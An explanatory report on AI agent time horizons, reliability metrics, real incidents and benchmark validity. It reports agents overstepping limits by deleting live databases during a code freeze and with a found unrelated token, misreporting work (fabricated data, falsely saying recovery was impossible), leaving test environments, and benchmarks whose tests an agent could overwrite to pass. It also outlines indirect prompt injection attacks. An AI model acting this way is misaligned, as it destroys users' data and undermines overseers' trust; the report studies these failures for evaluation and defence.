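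*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If the old ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of between four and a half and seven hours. At the current pace, that 80% horizon would reach 27 hours in seven to nine months.

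### How exact are the horizons?

The trend is better established than any single horizon estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR is running short of tasks hard enough to measure the best agents. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

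The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could bias the trend.

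Equal proportional increases in the horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult than 2-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. These criticisms concern METR's earlier tasks and may not apply in the same way to the new ones.

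### Do agents have a half-life?

For many jobs even 80% isn't good enough, and there is far too little data to measure 99% horizons directly. A theory of how success declines with length could fill the gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Success on a task of length *t* is then

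*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce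 the same curve.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the idea that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall as the task goes on. The best fit for every agent had a falling rate, as if an agent that got through the early part of a task became less likely to fail later.

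The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's original model gives a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. METR's type of curve gives about 16 minutes if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. A Weibull curve with the shape Ord considers typical of AI agents gives under 90 seconds. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

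The failure rate may also only appear to fall, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 92% of the easy one-hour tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. For two-hour tasks, the figures are 84% and 6%, or 45% overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, overall success on two-hour tasks would be 58% squared, or 34%. The average therefore declines more slowly than a single constant rate would predict, even though the agent's failure rate never changes within a task.

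Zhao proves that a success curve like METR's can't distinguish between these possibilities, but that repeated attempts can help. With a constant failure rate, passing a task four times in four attempts is as likely as passing a task four times as long once, so the 50% horizon for passing all four attempts should be a quarter of the ordinary one. If the failure rate fell during a task, the difference between the two horizons would be larger. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, the four-attempt horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one.

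Under Zhao's assumptions, that suggests the failure rate rises during a task. One assumption, which the data can't confirm, is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The result also disappears in METR's newer data when Zhao uses only the tasks with measured human times. Even if the rise is real, it may occur because tasks get harder for agents faster than the time people need for them increases. The safest conclusion is that METR's data don't show agents becoming more dependable as a task goes on.

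A more direct test is to lengthen the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs covering 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, a curve with a constant proportional loss per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. This favours something like Ord's original model, at least for these artificial tasks. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, so their results on shorter tasks would not have predicted the failure. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

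### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent can also make errors more often as earlier ones build up during a run, because a language model tends to continue the pattern in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

The experiments used a simple task in which each step needs only the latest result, so the researchers could delete older steps without removing anything the model needed. When Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, saw only its most recent steps, it stayed accurate for much longer. Prompting models to check their own work didn't fully remove the effect, and taking a majority vote among several answers hardly helped.

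Self-conditioning, in which mistakes left in the context make further mistakes more likely, matters for an agent that could otherwise recover. It makes no difference in the simple compounding argument, where the first mistake already makes the whole task fail. Summarising the context might help by removing old errors, but losing earlier steps is riskier for a coding agent than for a model doing a simple repetitive task. Sinha and colleagues tested 2025 models and found that those that reason before answering were much less prone to self-conditioning, so the effect may be weak in the reasoning models that run most agents in late 2026.

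### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

A user may care about more than the success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. The ranges below come from the researchers' public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is a perfect score.

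| Dimension | What its metrics measure | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness (three) | How well success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | 0.43–0.84 |
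| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

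The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. They found that accuracy had risen steadily over two years while reliability had improved only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the dashboard's latest additions, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

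Agents usually handled broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of a request changed. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

### Objections to the reliability scores

The consistency results look better after a correction. If *p* is an agent's success rate over its five attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

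(2*p* − 1)²

Under the corrected formula, an agent's outcome consistency on a task is 1 if it passes all five attempts or fails all five, and 0.36 if it passes four. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency between 0.30 and 0.75 in *New Paper*, a post introducing the work. After the correction, the dashboard's range is 0.55 to 0.87.

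The three most accurate agents on the dashboard, with success rates of 79% to 80%, score between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent with an independent 80% chance on every attempt would average about 0.49, so these agents, too, tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time. A score of 0.85 still means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results over five attempts, which is a serious problem for an unattended refund desk.

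An agent can score high on consistency by failing reliably. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency while succeeding only 16.7% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but predictability still partly depends on it. The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% scores 0.84. The second agent scores higher even though neither agent's stated confidence helps the user tell which answers are wrong.

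The claim that reliability has barely improved also depends partly on the scale. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the six highest reliability scores. The overall score rises only from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable, but the shortfall from a perfect score falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would give perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

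A review on the website PREreview objects to weighting the dimensions equally, since a bank might care much more about harmful errors than about varying costs. It also questions the use of self-reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the question, and of a language model to judge harm. The researchers add that they tested only one harness per benchmark. The τ-bench results cover just 26 customer-service tasks, so a single task changes an agent's success rate by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

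The dashboard uses AUROC to measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the highest score for any agent is 0.75. A company that had a person check only an agent's least confident work would therefore still miss many of its errors.

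## What goes wrong when agents act on real systems?

Two agents can make mistakes equally often and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each gets 10 of 1,000 tasks wrong (the figures here are invented). The first drafts reports, and a person spends ten minutes fixing each bad draft, or 100 minutes in all. The second manages a company's database. Nine of its mistakes also take ten minutes each to fix, but the tenth deletes customer records that staff need 100 hours to reconstruct. The second agent's mistakes therefore take about 60 times as long to fix.

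The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can undo the action and on how much the agent has permission to change. Reading outside text, such as an email or a web page, is also risky because the model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction.

A success rate doesn't reflect any of this, so Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately. Several of the same researchers explained the problem to a US standards agency in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person approves its work before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable if it acts without review.

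### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, an AI coding platform. The app was to give users access to a database of business contacts, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he had spent nine days on it. He then told the agent to make no more changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway.

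Lemkin said that the agent fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025), and that it told him recovery was impossible. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Replit did recover the data. If Lemkin had acted on the agent's claim, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Most of what is known about the conversation comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. In one of them, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model that has to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation, so the agent's account is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Nothing prevented the deletion because the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback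 among Replit's later fixes.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, and its founder wrote a detailed account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. When it had a problem with login credentials, it chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a token, a kind of password for software, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single deletion request to Railway, the hosting company. Nine seconds later, the volume and the live customer data on it had been deleted.

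When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and listed the rules it had broken. This was more accurate than what Replit's agent told Lemkin, but came too late to help. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

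Several safeguards could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | The agent broke them |
| Limited permissions | Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account |
| Confirmation | Railway's programming interface didn't ask for any |
| Undo | Railway's website allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its programming interface allowed none |
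| Backups | They disappeared from view along with the volume, and Crane's latest usable copy was three months old |

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway gave every token full powers. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through its programming interface.

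### Other reported incidents

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistakenly treated a live database as a test one, according to the Russian news site SecurityLab. The agent acknowledged the mistake, but backups restored only part of the data. An AI agent asked to renumber some pages accidentally deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and reached outside systems.

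*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the runs that caused no damage.

### What 20,574 coding sessions show

Logs of ordinary work give a better sense of how common and serious agents' failures are. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, from September 2024 to April 2026, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown made visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects.

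GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded those that the conversation didn't support, such as complaints made by the model rather than the developer. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred, as a percentage of episodes. An episode can belong to more than one category.

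| Failure | All | In a code editor | At the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Did more than the request covered | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
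| Issued a malformed command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, and nine of those affected the wider project or an outside system. In one episode, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed existing user data. The agent then proposed further changes that would have deleted the user database again.

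Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one for every 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a company with 200 sessions a day would have one every nine or ten days. But the true rate could be quite different, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, hard-to-reverse damage again occurred in less than 2% of episodes. This is a loose check, because 2% of 16,118 episodes would be more than 300.

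The study can't show what share of an agent's actions go wrong. It misses mistakes that the developer never noticed and ones that the developer fixed without comment. The people in it had also chosen to make their logs public, so private company work is underrepresented.

Where the log showed how an episode ended, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% of cases and corrected itself unprompted in only 3%. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, because episodes normally entered the study through a developer's objection. An agent that repaired its own mistake before anyone complained would rarely be counted.

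Tang and colleagues also found that episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. That share may have grown only because these two failures declined more slowly than faulty code did.

### When a document gives the orders

When an agent reads an email, the text enters the same context as the user's request. No fixed boundary separates the two, so the model has to infer which words express what the user wants. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an assistant summarising urgent emails might read a message telling it to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

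*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures from a competition that the security company Gray Swan held with AI developers and government institutes. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models from 2025 in 41 simulated scenarios. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message didn't reveal it. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the message.

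Of 271,588 attack attempts, 8,648 succeeded (about 3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer's models.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they can try many times, in which case the rate per attempt understates the danger.

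On a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt-injection attacks, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resists some attacks and is vulnerable to others, much as agents tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time.

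An attack's success depends at least as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reports, show no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

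Newer models appear to resist prompt injection better. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Both results come from the models' developers, and the tests differ, so the results don't show which model is more robust.

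In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, from every provider it tested. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, but its attacks used realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

Attacks also change, so an old test can make a model look safer than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan had repeated its competition five times by August 2026. Training on more attacks does not necessarily help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more examples left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

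### Limiting the damage

A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, but software that enforces permissions blocks a forbidden action whatever the model writes.

At PocketOS, a token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the live data. But if the web addresses that Crane managed belonged to the live system, his token needed access to that system. In that case, only a token limited to one type of operation would have allowed changes to the addresses and blocked deletions. Crane has called for such tokens.

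Being able to undo an agent's actions protects against mistakes that permissions let through. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to cancel the deletion. In the invented example of the two agents, making the deletion reversible in ten minutes would cut the total time lost to the second agent's mistakes from more than 100 hours to 100 minutes, even if its error rate stayed the same. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

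An agent can ask for confirmation before taking an irreversible action. Crane argues that the agent must not be able to confirm the action itself, and suggests sending the request by text message or email. It makes sense to ask only before consequential steps, since people who have to approve every small command may stop reading the requests.

The evidence for confirmation and undo comes mostly from incidents like these, not from controlled comparisons. Tang and colleagues' data offer some indirect support. Their percentages imply that agents damaged outside systems in about 0.6% of command-line episodes and 0.14% of code-editor episodes, and developers tend to supervise an agent more closely in an editor. But people also give command-line agents different jobs, such as deploying software, so closer supervision may explain only part of the difference.

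Multi-CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, protects groups of agents that pass work to one another. It extends CaMeL, a design in which the system plans its steps from the user's request alone, so that outside text can supply information but can't add steps. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. That is a small loss where attacks are likely, but the design addresses only injected instructions, not mistakes like that of the PocketOS agent, which deleted the database without any attacker telling it to.

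## How far can agent benchmarks be trusted?

Multi-CaMeL's record of blocking every attack depends partly on the benchmark, because a weak set of attacks would make almost any defence look strong. Agents' success rates also depend on the benchmarks used. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found errors of around 30 percentage points in well-known agent benchmarks, some of which made agents look better than they were and others worse.

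### What makes a score valid

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a rigorous benchmark. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability it is meant to test can complete its tasks and other agents can't. It has outcome validity if its evaluator passes all successful work and nothing else.

Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist contains specific checks for these conditions, such as whether anything from an earlier task remains in the environment, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether the tests cover unusual inputs. A third part covers reporting, including margins of error and known flaws.

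Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed evaluators in seven and incomplete reporting in all ten. The table shows the effects they measured, including those in CVE-Bench, a separate benchmark that they helped correct.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
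| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The word SLEEP in a database log counts as a successful attack of one type | 32.5 points too high |
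| OSWorld (the tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

In τ-bench, the agent should refuse 38% of the airline tasks, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so on these tasks the evaluator passes any run that doesn't change it. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o.

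SWE-Lancer's tests were stored in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could write to. Anyone can list the files in such an archive and overwrite them without the password, so an agent could replace each test with one that always passes. The existence of this shortcut doesn't show that any published score relied on it.

### How a faulty evaluator changes a ranking

Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, *r* the share of its correct work that the evaluator rejects, and *w* the share of its wrong work that the evaluator accepts. The agent's measured score is

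*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*w*

Suppose agent A really completes 60% of its tasks and agent B 50%. If the evaluator rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 30% of wrong work from both agents, A scores 66% and B scores 60%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk from ten points to six, but A still ranks above B.

Now suppose that B has learned in training to write code that passes typical tests even when it doesn't work, so the evaluator accepts 60% of B's wrong work. B's score rises to 75%, and it leads by nine points despite being the worse agent. Errors that favour one agent can therefore reverse a ranking, while errors that affect all agents equally change it only if they are extreme.

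When many agents have similar scores, a small grading error can change their ranking. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect code. Such grading errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs.

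They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. An agent fails these tests if it fixes the fault but gives its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

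About 82 tasks are flawed, which is 16.4% of the full benchmark even if the other 362 tasks are perfect. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, partly because project maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. But even when the original fix is good, the tests may reject a different one that works equally well.

### Solutions in the training data

The audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involves the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its private reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

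To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original fixes from a snippet of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a fix from the task's ID number alone. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

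These probes show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. If GPT-5.2 passed the 31 tasks only from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination on that scale could make it impossible to tell whether models had improved at all.

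The Decoder points out that a developer could have a strategic reason to call a benchmark contaminated if rivals do well on it. But the audit also implicated OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI later rejected the replacement benchmark it had recommended.

That replacement was SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and coding agents supervised by a researcher classified 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark.

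If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have weak tests that pass an incomplete fix. In others, the agent may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

Even a sound test covers only part of what users want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 code changes by agents. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an agent had written each change.

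Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards. On average, the share of tasks with an acceptable solution was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

The 24-point gap between the agents' test pass rates and the maintainers' approval rates depends on a human baseline. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

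The comparison with human programmers is uneven because they usually revise their changes after maintainers comment, while the agents had only one attempt. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the code-quality problems and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient than usual.

The study's small sample also makes its estimate of the trend uncertain. Approval seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this estimate came from five models and had a standard error of 5.5. When METR used only the four models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing or shrinking.

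Having few tasks causes a similar problem. OSWorld's Chrome section has 46 tasks, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points.

### Scores that are too low

An agent may score low because the test is faulty. In 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, the evaluator looked for parts of web pages that had since changed, and it scored one leading open agent 28 points too low. A harness can also make a model score below its ability, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did by discarding the model's reasoning.

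Underestimating a model's abilities matters most when a company is testing whether the model can do something dangerous. A failed attempt at a cyberattack is reassuring only if the agent had suitable tools, enough time and a working environment. OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions about releasing models, so a broken test could lead it to apply too few safeguards.

### Why better agents are harder to measure

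As agents improve, a benchmark's flaws account for a larger share of the remaining failures. An agent that passes 30% of SWE-bench Verified fails 350 tasks, and the 82 flawed tasks could explain less than a quarter of those failures. An agent that passes 80.9% fails about 95, so flawed tasks could explain most of its failures. A stronger agent may also find shortcuts that a weaker one missed, as happened in some of Anthropic's training environments.

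A benchmark also needs tasks that the best agents still fail, and these take a lot of skilled work to make. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. At METR's earlier rate of about four human attempts per task, timing people on a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours. Fifty such tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four years for one full-time engineer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which is understandable given the work that timing people would require.

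Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its suite in January, the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The statistical analysis also matters more when few tasks separate the best models. A correction METR (2026) described in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

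Some of the November tasks have no answer that software can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, according to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks that software can't check, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

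Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to everyday work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which would make the extrapolated horizons roughly nine hours and six hours.

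These ratios don't measure an error in METR's tests, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, and employees' tasks may depend on company knowledge that no benchmark supplies. Still, the gap is too large to treat a time horizon as the length of job an agent can take over in an office.

Better models make part of checking a benchmark for flaws easier. OpenAI's coding agents could inspect tasks, run tests and examine failed attempts across a whole benchmark, which used to be too expensive. But they missed problems that the engineers found, including many of the tests that let incomplete work pass.

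### What developers and outsiders can see

Developers can examine their own models more closely than anyone else can. OpenAI could read GPT-5.2's private reasoning and find the recalled parameter there, but it had to question rival models to get the same kind of evidence. Developers also know what is in their training data and can observe how their staff use agents. But they choose which results to publish, and high scores help them sell their models.

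Independent evaluators can test every model in the same setup, as the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This removes one source of unfairness, but the benchmark's broken tasks remain, and a shared setup may suit some models better than others. Independent evaluators also have fewer resources than developers. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements or make it skip a model, so the developer's figures may be the only ones available when a model comes out.

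An outside evaluator can learn more by working inside an AI company, but may not be free to publish what it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they relied on redacted material. Readers therefore get an outside judgement but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

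### What to ask before relying on a result

Someone deciding whether to use an agent should look for these details:

- The exact model, test date, reasoning setting, harness, tools and limits on time or steps.
- What the evaluator inspects, and how often it agrees with careful human reviewers. If the evaluator is a language model, it should have evidence beyond the agent's own account, since confident false reports can fool it.
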